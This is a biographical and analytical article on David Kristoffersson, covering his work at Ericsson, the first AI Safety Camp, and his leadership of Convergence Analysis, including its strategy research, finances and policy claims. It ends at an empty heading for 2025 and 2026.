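# David Kristoffersson: Career, Leadership of Convergence Analysis and Public Views

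## From Ericsson to existential risk research

David Kristoffersson is a former project manager at the Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson. He founded Convergence Analysis with Justin Shovelain and became its chief executive. Convergence Analysis, or Convergence, is a nonprofit that studies how to reduce existential risk (x-risk) from advanced technology. On the discussion site LessWrong, Kristoffersson calls it "an x-risk research and impact organization". He also helped organise the first AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers that began in 2018 and still runs.

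An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second part of this definition covers outcomes that people would survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, but not a disaster that kills millions and leaves humanity able to rebuild. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Michael Aird, a colleague of Kristoffersson's at Convergence, worried that readers would take this to mean complete destruction and suggested adding "the vast majority of" before "humanity's long-term potential". Kristoffersson replied that Ord's definition worked well and that four more words were not generally worth it, though expanding it could help in discussing a particular point.

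Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to do good. Its members put money and careers into causes such as global poverty, animal welfare and reducing existential risk. Many who chose existential risk did so because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. On this view, if far more people could live in the future than are alive now, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction matters a great deal. But someone who expects a catastrophe within a few decades has reason enough to work on existential risk without any view about the distant future.

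### Ericsson

Most of the detail about Kristoffersson's earlier career comes from one paragraph, his organiser profile in the camp's founding proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp* (McGrath, Ellen, Linsefors and colleagues, 2018), published in early February 2018. He probably wrote the profile himself, since a LessWrong moderator's comment under the proposal addresses the poster as David.

According to the profile, he has a BS in computer engineering and worked as a software engineer and as an R&D project manager at Ericsson. There he led a project of 30 experienced software engineers who built "many-core software development tools". He dealt with five stakeholder organisations inside the company, worked out strategy, made the high-level technical decisions and coordinated varied subprojects in seven cities on two continents. The profile doesn't include his university or any dates.

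A core is the part of a processor that carries out a program's instructions. An ordinary laptop has a few cores, while a many-core chip has dozens or hundreds working at once. That suits telecommunications, where a network handles signals from many phones at the same time and can divide the work among cores. Many-core chips are hard to program because the programmer has to divide the program into pieces that can run at the same time, and any part that can't be divided limits the gain in speed. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, the program can never run more than ten times faster, however many cores the chip has. The pieces can also interfere with each other. Two cores may change the same memory in an unpredictable order, or each may wait forever for the other to finish. The users of his team's product would have been other programmers, since development tools for such chips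 typically include compilers, which translate code into instructions for the cores, debuggers, which help find faults like these, and profilers, which measure how long each part of a program takes.

Kristoffersson's background differed from that of most of his fellow organisers. Tom McGrath was a doctoral student in mathematics at Imperial College, Linda Linsefors had a PhD in theoretical physics, and Nandi Schoots had a research master's in pure mathematics. Kristoffersson's profile lists no research degree or publications, but he had experience running a large technical project across several sites.

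### The Future of Humanity Institute

According to the profile, he entered the field in roughly the year before February 2018. In that time he did contract work for the Future of Humanity Institute, explored research projects in machine learning and AI strategy with its researchers, and began working with Convergence on existential risk strategy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that ran from 2005 to 2024. Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The institute brought philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists together to study big-picture questions about civilisation, and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. Its early work dealt largely with the ethics of human enhancement. In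 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and AI safety and governance became one of its signature subjects.

Kristoffersson had joined one of the first places where people studied AI risk as an academic subject. According to Sandberg, the institute would look for a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract able people, and move on once the field could continue without it.

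The profile doesn't describe the contract work or give its length. It supports calling him a contractor who explored projects alongside the institute's researchers, but not a member of the research staff.

Kristoffersson's reasons for leaving a career in software are harder to establish, because neither the profile nor his comments on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, include a first-person account of how he came to effective altruism. He did regard the move as reversible. In *All of David_Kristoffersson's Comments + Replies*, he advised people struggling to find their place in the movement to have a good plan B and offered himself as an example, since he could "always go back to the software industry". He added that many skills are easier to learn in the for-profit and wider world than at an effective altruism organisation.

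### The AI Safety Research Camp

Linsefors had the idea for the camp. *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards* (2018), the organisers' report that she co-wrote that June, traces it to her search for other AI safety researchers to work with. She took the problem to the Effective Altruism Global London conference in November 2017 and left with a vague plan for a research retreat. McGrath overheard her describing it and got involved. Linsefors then met Remmelt Ellen, and they set up a Facebook group and a form for registering interest. Kristoffersson and Schoots found the group and joined the first organisers' call. The core team was complete within a week. The report lists Kristoffersson's role as "international connector" without explaining the title.

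Kristoffersson seems to have taken part in the research as well. He later said that he and Shovelain were both "on the strategy team" of the first camp. This most likely means one of the participants' teams, since policy and strategy was one of the camp's research topics.

The camp addressed a shortage of supervisors. In early 2018 more people wanted to do AI safety research than the few experts in the field had time to train. McGrath and colleagues proposed a format that would take little of the experts' time. Participants would suggest the projects and do the work in small groups, with far looser supervision than a doctoral student gets. An adviser would spend one or two sessions of several hours on the project proposals at the start, and about the same amount of time commenting on draft papers at the end. Informal enquiries had suggested that experts would agree to this but would be reluctant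 to make an ongoing commitment.

About 20 researchers were to work in teams of three to five. Besides policy and strategy, they could choose machine learning safety, human values, or agent foundations, which is the mathematical study of how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions. The plan had four phases:

1. From December 2017 to April 2018 the organisers would develop the project, recruit researchers and look for advisers.
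2. From 12 to 22 April they would test the format at a small camp on Gran Canaria.
3. From April to July the teams would choose and refine their projects and explore them online, for five to ten hours a week.
4. In July or August everyone would meet for two weeks of full-time work, probably in the UK, and turn the results into first drafts of papers.

The design had a drawback, acknowledged in the proposal. A project that a new team can finish in a few months has to be tractable, close to existing work and easy to split between several people, which favours small extensions of earlier research. The organisers accepted this because they were aiming partly to produce researchers, who could take on riskier questions later. This seems a reasonable compromise for a training programme, though it means that the papers alone are a poor measure of whether the camp worked.

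They set three targets. By the end of the summer camp, three of five groups would have initial results and a first draft that their advisers found promising. Within six months, the research community would consider three or more draft papers promising. Within a year, three or more participants would have funding or a research role in AI safety or strategy.

The organisers had a 12-person apartment for the pilot, but in February 32 people applied, mostly with strong applications. They booked a whole hostel instead and ran the full camp in April, which gave them three months less to plan. They accepted 25 people, but four could not come. Five teams prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together on Gran Canaria for ten days. The camp cost only €11,572, or about €550 per participant, not counting some items that the organisers paid for themselves. The Centre for Effective Altruism,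 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on AI safety) and private donors covered this cost.

The June report came out about a month after the camp, too early to show much about the longer-term targets. One team was preparing a paper. Another had written a blog post and was contributing code to a public set of safety test environments. A third, which studied bounded rationality (how agents decide with limited time and computing power), had won funding from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to continue. Linsefors and her co-author judged it too soon to say whether three promising drafts would follow, but thought it plausible. Their comparison leaves out the first target, which was three promising drafts by the end of the camp. The camp probably missed it, since only one team was listed as writing a paper. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the teams had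 about six weeks to prepare online instead of the planned three months or so.

The careers target looks much better, since the organisers declared it met within a month, but they didn't name the three people or say how many of them the Christiano grant accounted for. At least two participants changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence in doing research. But the report notes that many participants were already junior researchers or had already made up their minds. Some would presumably have found funding or a post without the camp, and there was no comparison group to show how many.

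The camp itself suffered from the shortage of supervisors. Many senior researchers were slow to answer requests for advice. If the organisers waited until the teams had settled on topics, the answers might come too late, but if they wrote earlier, they would end up asking people who specialised in something else. The teams had to approach advisers themselves, choosing from those the organisers had found. Some did get comments on their proposals from established researchers, including Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans, who had both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. This first edition suggests that a motivated group can do a fair amount with very little supervision. It doesn't show that the format made much better use of experts' time, because the organisers never got the advising scheme working as planned.

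Most of the original organisers were exhausted by the end and did not intend to lead another camp soon. Some participants took over and arranged a second one in Prague that October with the Czech effective altruism association.

The camp still runs, in a different form. *AI Safety Camp 11* describes a three-month online programme, from January to April 2026, in which people apply to join projects the organisers have already selected. For the following edition, AI Safety Camp sought $126,000 to cover basic costs, including salaries for organisers, whereas the first camp had relied on volunteers. Cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory of training programmes, listed the latest period for team applications as 13 to 29 November 2026. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, the organisers count $1.4 million in grants later received by projects that started at the camp.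 The only grant listed for the edition Kristoffersson helped to run is $30,000 to the bounded rationality team.

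## Founding Convergence and the case for strategy research

Kristoffersson stayed with Convergence after the first camp, and it became his main work. His partner there, Justin Shovelain, has a master's degree in computer science and bachelor's degrees in computer science, mathematics and physics. Shovelain lists earlier work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Applied Rationality (which teaches reasoning techniques), the EA Global conferences and Founders Fund, a venture capital firm.

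Convergence has three starting dates, depending on what counts as a start. Its launch announcement traces Convergence Analysis to a research collaboration that the two men ran with various others from 2017 to 2021. The legal entity dates from 2018, according to both Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax returns, and Cause IQ's *Program areas at Convergence Analysis*. Siviq lists California as its legal home. Convergence launched publicly as an institute only in March 2024, after about two years of building a team. In the forum posts of 2019 or 2020, "Convergence" therefore means the small research group that preceded the institute.

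### What strategy research is

*A case for strategy research*, a forum post by Siebe Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, gives the founders' reasons for starting Convergence. Rozendal wrote it as a research assistant at Convergence, Shovelain provided many of the ideas, and Kristoffersson did "a lot of editorial work". Kristoffersson clearly shared the position, but his comments under the post are better evidence of his own thinking.

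"A case for strategy research" defines strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal", which here is to minimise existential risk. "High-level" refers to distance from action, not to importance or quality. The definition is part of a larger scheme called the research spine of effective altruism, in which the results of each level inform the level below.

| Level | Question | Example |
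|---|---|---|
| Values research | What should we value? | Does the long-run future matter enough to make reducing existential risk the goal? |
| Strategy research | Given the goal, how can we best achieve it? | How should we divide resources between the risks, given how large and how near each one is? |
| Tactics research | Given the plan, how should we execute it? | How can we build trust between the US and Chinese governments on AI development? |
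| Implementation | None: people act on the plan | Arranging talks between officials of the two governments |

Two other kinds of research support the spine. Informing research finds out what the world is like, and improvement research develops better methods. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of someone who learns of a better way to write genes. That person can't tell what to do about it without some view of how it changes the risks.

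Cause prioritisation overlaps with strategy research but also includes questions about values. The choice between working on existential risk and on farm animal welfare depends largely on values, whereas comparing AI with pandemics after choosing existential risk is strategy research. Technical research usually starts from an answer to a strategic question. An engineer who develops a method for controlling AI systems has assumed, perhaps without thinking about it, that this is a good use of effort. Carrying out a policy is even further down the spine. Lobbying for a law is implementation, and working out how to get governments to cooperate on it is tactics research. Rozendal and colleagues accept that the line between strategy and tactics is blurry, and that a study of how to design national AI policies could be both.

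### The argument for more of it

The argument starts from the claim that people working on existential risk roughly agree on their goal and that further reflection is unlikely to change it much. If that were false, strategy research would be premature, because researchers could spend years on questions that turn out not to matter.

The next premise is that the field doesn't know how to reach the goal. With strategic clarity, it would know who the relevant actors are, what they can do, how their actions might shape the future, which plans are good and how to rank them, and that it has missed nothing important. Rozendal and colleagues thought the field had only a basic understanding of each. Falling short of this standard doesn't prove much, because it is very demanding and probably no field could be sure it had missed nothing important. Their open questions are more persuasive, because different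 answers would change where money and people go. These questions include how existential risk is distributed over its possible causes, when an AI takeoff would happen, and how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse.

Research also has to be able to answer such questions with reasonable resources. As evidence that it can, "A Case for Strategy Research" cites two discoveries that changed the field's priorities, namely that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. For future research, it offers only the belief that some attempts can succeed, and says it is hard to predict which. One LessWrong commenter asked why anyone should expect results when people are so bad at prediction in most of these areas. Kristoffersson replied that getting better at prediction required strategy research, which didn't really address the commenter's doubt that such research could improve prediction.

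Acting too early is also dangerous. Someone who approaches the wrong policymakers, or the right ones badly, may make governments less willing to take existential risk seriously, and the damage may be hard to undo. Strategy research is less likely to do direct harm because its recommendations are general and leave more time to catch mistakes. But an EA Forum commenter named Max pointed out that people can also learn from the world without trying to change it, for example by interviewing government staff. Rozendal agreed, and said that they should have written "affecting" or "changing" instead of "interacting". I think this concedes a lot, because the premise now counts against big interventions but not against fieldwork.

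The last premise concerns timing. Rozendal and colleagues propose that the total value of research at each level follows an S-curve. Progress is slow at first, because the level above is still unclear and the questions are vague and tangled. It speeds up once researchers have sorted out the questions and each good result leads to several more. It slows again when researchers have solved the big questions or found them intractable, and by then the next level down offers more value for the same effort. Rozendal and colleagues conclude that a field should "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information", and that for existential risk this level is strategy. Their claim is about where extra resources should go, so it leaves room for some tactics research and even some implementation.

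They offer no data for the curve or for the field's position on it. This matters because more strategy research is a good investment at the flat bottom of the curve but a poor one at the flat top. The two ends look alike to researchers in the field, since progress is slow and large questions remain open at both.

The case for strategy research also depends on how much time is left before a possible catastrophe. Strategic insights take time to turn into plans, so the sooner a catastrophe might come, the better it is to act on the current best guess. Rozendal and colleagues were unsure about AI timelines and reluctant to act as if timelines were short. By its 2024 launch, Convergence Analysis was writing that timelines had shortened, which weakens this part of the case.

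"A Case for Strategy Research" says that such research could do harm by wasting resources, confusing important actors, or uncovering dangerous information. The last two risks led to an argument on LessWrong over the paper's advice to publish more. One critic thought that public strategy work probably did net harm, since good work would run into dangerous information and bad work would create confusion. Kristoffersson answered that if people could discuss Bostrom's *Superintelligence* publicly, they could discuss the non-hazardous parts of strategy too. Another commenter, Wei Dai, was concerned that much of the discussion was already happening privately, at places like the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI. Kristoffersson favoured semi-independent teams that explored different questions but stayed in touch, and thought ten active people could sustain a lively public discussion.

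### Max's objections

Max welcomed the attempt to spell out a framework but thought its levels should inform one another, since trying out tactics can show that a strategy is wrong. Rozendal and colleagues had mentioned this only in passing. He was pessimistic about strategy research done without tactics or data, and thought effective altruists had already done most of the useful research of this kind on existential risk.

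He also asked for examples of valuable past strategy research and asked how Convergence would do its own. He would have expected to be able to name more valuable results from the previous five years, given the resources that the Future of Humanity Institute and others had put in. He preferred modest factual projects, such as collecting better data on AI inputs and outputs or interviewing US officials about their understanding of AI.

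Kristoffersson agreed that the spine "glosses over a lot of the important dynamics" and that examples would help the argument. He said he was considering two follow-up posts, one on concrete projects and one setting out a research agenda. He remained more optimistic about what strategy research could find. He thought it needed some tactics and data, but that a fairly small amount would be enough. He argued that the idea of existential risk reduction had itself come out of research, and that the field needed more work of that type. Max replied that Convergence could prove him wrong by delivering valuable results within the next few years. Kristoffersson hoped to do so "sooner rather than later", but added that foundational research might need time.

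Neither planned post would have supplied the past examples, but Rozendal offered two on LessWrong. One was Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent. The other was work on the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when several people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them is likely to take it even if the rest think it harmful. Both are evidence that strategy research can produce useful ideas, but since they came from the Future of Humanity Institute, they are not evidence that a new group could do the same.

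Kristoffersson's later forum posts don't include a follow-up on concrete projects. The closest match is *Crucial questions for longtermists*, which uses the spine to collect strategy-level questions and breaks them into smaller ones, but it isn't among his posts either. He does list a research agenda, *AI Clarity: An Initial Research Agenda*, but it belongs to the institute's work from 2024 and covers AI scenarios, not existential risk strategy as a whole.

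### State Space of X-Risk Trajectories

*State Space of X-Risk Trajectories* (Kristoffersson and Shovelain, 2020), a piece of strategy research that Convergence published, is a better test of Max's challenge. It proposed a way to draw humanity's position and direction on a graph. Shovelain developed the core ideas, and Kristoffersson was the lead writer and editor.

In their main example, the horizontal axis is the world's distance from "unfriendly" AI, meaning existential catastrophe. The vertical axis is its distance from "friendly" AI, meaning a future permanently safe from existential risk. The world starts in the upper right, far from both. When either distance falls below zero, the world has entered that future and can't leave it. A trajectory is the path the world takes through this space. Time has no axis, so the world can follow the same path quickly or slowly, and may advance suddenly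 when someone has an important insight.

Suppose that the world is 100 units from friendly AI and 10 from unfriendly AI, figures that Rozendal used in a comment under the post. Suppose also that each year it moves five units towards friendly AI and one towards unfriendly AI. Progress on safety looks five times as fast, yet catastrophe arrives after 10 years, when the world is only halfway to safety. In general, if *G* and *B* are the distances to the good and bad futures, and *g* and *b* are the speeds towards them, the good future comes first only if

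*G*/*g* < *B*/*b*, or equivalently *g*/*b* > *G*/*B*.

Here *G*/*B* is 10, so the world has to approach safety more than ten times as fast as it approaches catastrophe. Waiting makes this harder, because after six years the distances are 70 and 4 and the required ratio has risen to 17.5.

Kristoffersson and Shovelain did not recommend a particular intervention. Rozendal drew a practical rule from their model that a project helps only if the ratio of its progress towards the good future to its progress towards the bad one is at least the ratio of the two distances. Suppose friendly AI is 100 units away and unfriendly AI is 10 units away, a ratio of 10. A project that brings friendly AI 20 units closer and unfriendly AI four units closer would leave the distances at 80 and 6, a ratio of about 13. The world would be worse placed, even though the project would seem beneficial by ordinary standards.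 If it brought unfriendly AI only one unit closer, the ratio would fall to about 9 and the world would be better placed. Rozendal suggested that funders could reject projects on this basis, though he doubted that governments could enforce such a policy while competing with one another.

Another commenter, Adam Shimi, used the model to explain why he wanted to move from distributed computing to AI safety. He reasoned that general technological research speeds the world along its existing path, while safety research can change that path. Kristoffersson said this was exactly the kind of intuition he wanted the model to convey. In the example, doubling both speeds would only bring the catastrophe forward from year 10 to year 5.

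The model provides no way to determine the real numbers. Kristoffersson and Shovelain left the unit of distance open, suggesting work hours, computing time and probability among other possibilities, and acknowledged that measurement would be difficult because nobody knows all the possible designs for advanced AI. They wanted to replace single points and paths with probability distributions, which is more realistic but requires even more numbers. One of the main disagreements about safety research is whether people can make progress towards friendly AI without also approaching unfriendly AI, and anyone using the model has to assume an answer.

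Researchers can use the model to locate a disagreement. Two of them may agree on how a funding programme would change the path but disagree on whether it would be enough, because one thinks unfriendly AI is much closer. Seeing this on a graph could save them a long argument about the programme itself. This is a useful but modest result, and it fits Max's view fairly well. Kristoffersson and Shovelain themselves wrote that the approach "won't do much good" unless someone calibrates it or combines it with more applied work.

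### Other work from 2017 to 2021

Convergence's other main forum project in early 2020 dealt with information hazards, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. Kristoffersson had told the LessWrong critics that this was a priority. The posts, collected in *Information hazards and downside risks*, were meant to clarify the concepts and give researchers rules of thumb for handling these risks. Two of them carry both Kristoffersson's and Shovelain's names: *Mapping downside risks and information hazards* and *Information hazards: Why you should care and what you can do*. The introductory post, *What are information hazards*, only thanks the two men for feedback. Shovelain alone wrote several posts on COVID-19 in April 2020.

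Kristoffersson also posted *The 'far future' is not just the far future* and an announcement for the AI and X-risk Strategy Unconference, a meeting whose participants set the agenda. When people worried that strategy discussions among novices might be risky, he replied that the same worry would rule out similar meetups at EA Global. He wrote that the task was to work out what to talk about rather than to stop talking.

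Convergence Analysis says it also advised individuals and groups outside the forums during these years. It names one, the venture capital firm Lionheart Ventures, but doesn't describe the advice, say which founder gave it, or report whether the firm changed any investment because of it.

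## Leading Convergence as an institute

### Kristoffersson's role and the accounts

Convergence's tax returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024 list Kristoffersson as CEO, working 40 hours a week. These are Form 990s, which US nonprofits file every year. The 2023 return on Siviq lists Shovelain as president of the board, also working 40 hours a week, and Kristian Rönn and Andrew Stewart as board members working one hour a week each. The board, which approves the CEO's pay, has three voting members, so Kristoffersson apparently has no vote on it.

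In the 2024 return, Shovelain's title changes to "President & CEO", while Kristoffersson's is still "CEO". They may share the job, or the new title may be a mistake, since the same return misspells Shovelain's name.

Convergence has no employees. It paid research contractors $452,641 in 2023, and its return for 2024 lists $661,173 in "team fees". About half of its 2024 spending went abroad, to twelve countries, with the UK receiving the most. The returns show no pay for Kristoffersson or any other officer. He may still have been paid, because the returns show no salaries for anyone, while Convergence's own budget for 2024 includes $768,000 for "salaries and associated costs". Convergence seems to count contractors' fees as salaries.

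Convergence spent part of its money on two outside projects that it hosted under fiscal sponsorship. In this arrangement, an established charity receives and administers money for a project, so the project doesn't need to set up its own charity. Modeling Cooperation, led by Jonas Müller, builds models of competition between groups developing advanced AI. Technologies for Pandemic Defence, led by Aman Patel, simulates outbreaks and develops policy proposals. The figures below come from the returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024 on Siviq.

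| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $251,000 | $336,147 | $964,890 |
| Total spending | $136,198 | $667,844 | $978,010 |
| Convergence's own research | $11,708 | $284,517 | $701,434 |
| Modeling Cooperation | $58,145 | $113,591 | $28,628 |
| Technologies for Pandemic Defence | $17,840 | $86,446 | $26,630 |
| Hosted projects as a share of programme spending | 87% | 41% | 7% |
| Net assets at year end | $1,023,401 | $691,704 | $678,584 |

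Under Kristoffersson, Convergence spent far more on hosted projects than on its own research in 2022. In 2024 it spent about sixty times as much on its own research as it had in 2022. It funded much of this expansion with money left over from 2021, when it received $809,396 and spent less than $60,000. It drew on this reserve in 2023, spending nearly twice its income.

It is hard to judge from the returns what the projects achieved. All three describe Modeling Cooperation's work in nearly identical words, and each mentions an "early draft" of a paper on windfall clauses, which are promises by AI companies to share extreme profits. No independent accountant audited the accounts in any of these years.

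### The 2024 relaunch

*Announcing Convergence Analysis* (Kristoffersson and Cheng, 2024) introduced the institute, which had a team of ten, on 7 March 2024. Deric Cheng, a former software engineer, led its work on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and norms that steer how people build and use AI.

The founders had earlier researched existential risk in general, but the institute concentrated on transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. Besides shorter timelines, Convergence Analysis gave two reasons for this focus. The first was that too few people were studying how AI development might unfold, how likely each path was and how it would affect society. The second was that dozens of public calls for AI regulation lacked detailed analysis of the policies' feasibility, effectiveness and possible side effects, so a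 policymaker who wanted an informed view had to spend weeks going through scattered material.

The institute started with three programmes. Scenario Research, soon renamed AI Clarity, would map possible futures and compare strategies for dealing with them. The governance programme would examine specific proposals, such as a register of AI chips. AI Awareness would reach the public through a book, a podcast and teaching.

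The governance programme partly answered Max's objection that strategy research needed contact with tactics and data. In the terms of the research spine, it was mostly tactics research, since it studied how proposals that others had already made would work. Kristoffersson and Cheng promised a chip registration report and a review of AI regulation within three months, and Cheng published them on schedule, on 12 April and 28 May.

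### How scenario planning works

Scenario planning means preparing for several possible futures instead of forecasting a single one. *AI Clarity*, the Convergence Analysis research agenda that Kristoffersson posted in 2024, explains why forecasting seemed insufficient. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from a long tournament on existential risks. Both the subject experts and the "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, rated AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. But the experts' estimates were much higher, and the two groups still disagreed after months of debate. When careful forecasters can't agree on the size of a risk, policymakers have to plan without an agreed estimate.

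The agenda defines an AI scenario as a possible pathway of AI development and deployment, including its social side. It can be as detailed as a year-by-year story or as broad as "TAI arrives as a collection of separate services". The research has two halves. In the first, researchers explore scenarios:

1. They identify ways in which AI could lead to an existential catastrophe.
2. They collect the scenarios that other people have proposed.
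3. They choose the parameters, or key features, on which these scenarios differ.
4. They combine different values of the parameters to produce scenarios that nobody has proposed yet.

*Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-risk*, by Convergence researcher Corin Katzke, is a small example. Its two parameters are whether transformative AI will by default be agentic (pursue goals through its own actions) and whether it will by default seek power. Katzke outlined four scenarios and matched each with ways to reduce the risk. Two yes-or-no parameters are easy to handle, but ten would produce 1,024 combinations, so the choice of parameters largely determines which futures the researchers examine.

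In the second half, they collect existing strategy proposals, estimate how well each would perform in every scenario, and recommend those that best reduce existential risk "across all plausible scenarios".

This last step is harder than it looks because the strategy with the better worst case can have the worse average. Suppose that TAI arrives in either 5 or 20 years, and that researchers give two strategies scores out of ten. An international treaty that takes a decade to negotiate scores 9 if TAI arrives in 20 years and 1 if it arrives in 5. An emergency plan that governments could adopt next year scores 5 if TAI arrives in 20 years and 4 if it arrives in 5. The emergency plan has the better worst case, but if the two timelines are equally likely, the treaty has the better average, 5 against 4.5. The treaty's average stays higher as long as the 20-year timeline is more than about 43% likely.

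A planner who cares about the average outcome therefore needs a forecast. One who considers only the worst case doesn't need exact probabilities, but still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. Convergence Analysis presented scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, which seems right. Scenario planning is probably most useful for revealing strategies that depend heavily on one assumption, like the treaty here.

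The agenda prioritized scenarios in which TAI arrives within about ten years, because those would leave society the least time to prepare. The evaluation half, called "AI strategy research", continued the founders' original subject in a narrower form.

Convergence later carried out the evaluation step in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, a collaboration with Sammy Martin of Polaris Ventures. The paper compared three approaches: cooperative development, a bid by one side for strategic advantage, and a global moratorium. It tested them against different timelines and different assumptions about how hard it is to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals. An earlier article on "theories of victory" argued that AI governance lacked stated criteria for success and proposed three ways to reach lasting safety: an international moratorium, a powerful overseer called an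 "AI Leviathan", and defensive acceleration, which means speeding up protective technologies.

### Threshold 2030 and the other work of 2024

Convergence Analysis published its 2024 Impact Review in March 2025, and Kristoffersson posted it on LessWrong. The review lists 20 articles for the year, over 170 pages from AI Clarity and over 300 from the governance programme. It also lists an AI Scenarios Network of more than 30 researchers, 23 podcast episodes and 184,000 views on TikTok. These figures measure output and audience, not whether the work reduced risk.

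The largest event was Threshold 2030, a conference in Boston in October 2024. Convergence ran it with Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The 25 participants included economists, AI policy experts and forecasters. They worked through the economic consequences of three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In three exercises, they described life and work in each scenario (worldbuilding), traced how AI would affect economic outcomes (causal modelling), and then made forecasts.

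The organisers of Threshold 2030, a scenario-planning conference, supplied the scenarios so that people who disagreed about timelines could discuss the same future without settling the disagreement first. The event cost $77,000 and led to a 200-page report in February 2025. The conference clearly influenced Convergence, where economic policy after TAI became the largest project the following year.

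The review also includes *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which has 49 chapters and 75 contributors. Justin Bullock, a senior researcher at Convergence, produced and edited it. Work on it began in 2020, well before Convergence had a research institute, so it is better evidence of Bullock's standing than of what the new institute could do in a year. Another senior researcher, Christopher DiCarlo, hosted the podcast and wrote *Building a God*, a 352-page book on AI for general readers.

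### Kristoffersson's own share of the research

Kristoffersson's name is on few of these works. LessWrong's index of posts about the organisation, *Convergence Analysis (org)*, credits Katzke with the article that introduced scenario planning for existential risk, published in February 2024, a month before the relaunch. The same index credits Zershaaneh Qureshi with a long review of AI timelines and Cheng with the chip registration report. LessWrong credits the Threshold 2030 report to Cheng, Bullock, Deger Turan of Metaculus and Elliot Mckernon. Katzke and a co-author wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues that a race to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. As CEO, Kristoffersson presumably helped to choose and shape this research, but the bylines can't show how much.

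Kristoffersson co-wrote a report with Cheng and Bullock on training data attribution, the attempt to identify which training examples led an AI model to produce a given output. The most direct test would be to remove one example, train the model again and see how the output changes. Retraining a large model for every example would be far too expensive, so researchers estimate the effect instead. A developer could use the results to find the source of a false answer or to work out whose writing contributed to an output.

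The report examined possible uses of these methods and the prospects for their adoption. The Future of Life Foundation, a sister organisation of FLI, commissioned the research. According to Kristoffersson, the team did the work in June 2024, and the report appeared in January 2025. Convergence Analysis says that the foundation gave "highly positive feedback", but the report carries a disclaimer that its views are not the foundation's. Its subject is more technical than his earlier work on strategy, and his name comes last in the byline, which suggests he had a smaller part in the writing.

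### Claims of policy influence

The Impact Review makes two main claims about policy. Both are based on work by Convergence's staff, mainly a report on AI model registries written with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The report proposes requiring AI developers to register their most capable models with a national government.

The first claim concerns the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the US Commerce Department. Convergence Analysis says that its consultation "directly informed" the bureau's proposed rule on reporting by developers of powerful AI models. This is doubtful because the bureau published the proposed rule in September 2024, while Convergence dates its registry report to October. Convergence may have shared earlier drafts, but elsewhere in the review it says only that it "consulted on" the proposed rule. That wording fits a comment submitted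 during the public comment period after publication, which could have influenced a final rule but not the proposal.

The second claim is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes specific language from Convergence's recommendations. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code was still a draft when the review came out, and several of the hundreds of organisations commenting on it may have asked for similar wording. The review doesn't quote the language, so a reader can't compare it with the code.

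Convergence Analysis also says its chip report led to a joint proposal for an AI chip registry with researchers from three other think tanks, including RAND. The proposal reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2024 through Congressman Michael McCaul, but went no further. This claim is more credible because Convergence names the partners and the politician and admits that the effort stalled.

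All of these accounts come from a Convergence document that ends with a request for funding. They are good evidence that its staff took part in policy discussions, but they give little reason to think that any government decided differently as a result.

### Money

The Impact Review gives a budget of $950,000 for 2024, close to the $978,010 in the tax return. Besides the cost of the conference and $768,000 for staff, the budget includes $25,000 for travel and $40,000 to publicize DiCarlo's book.

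Convergence raised about $800,000 that year. About $300,000 came from earlier commitments. FLI awarded $280,000 under a call for proposals on the concentration of power, and another $77,000 for Threshold 2030. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder of existential risk work, gave $87,000, and new individual donors gave $50,000. The tax return shows about $165,000 more in contributions than this total. Money for hosted projects may explain part of the gap, but the return lists only $20,000 in grants for them.

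Outside records suggest that Convergence relied on very few sources of funding. Grantable's *Convergence Analysis*, a summary of grants in tax filings, lists $1.1 million in grants from four institutions between 2020 and 2024. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, provided $701,000, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation $320,000. Cause IQ lists a Founders Pledge grant of exactly $251,000, the same as Convergence's whole income for 2022. It also lists $250,000 from DAFgiving360 that Grantable leaves out. DAFgiving360 manages accounts from which individuals recommend donations, so the record doesn't identify the original donor.

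In March 2025, Convergence expected to run out of money in June. It planned to spend $875,000 that year, and needed $440,000 to reach the end of the year and another $440,000 for a six-month reserve. The $422,437 in cash it held at the end of 2024 would have lasted just under six months at the planned rate, which fits the June date. That calculation leaves out $200,000 of new donations from January and February and $256,147 of "other assets" in the tax return. Some of this money may have been unavailable for general use.

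The review nevertheless set out plans for growth. With $880,000, Convergence could keep its team of nine until July 2026. With $1.85 million, it would add five people, including a fundraiser who could reduce its dependence on effective altruist donors. With $4.15 million, it would add eleven people.

### 2025 and 2026

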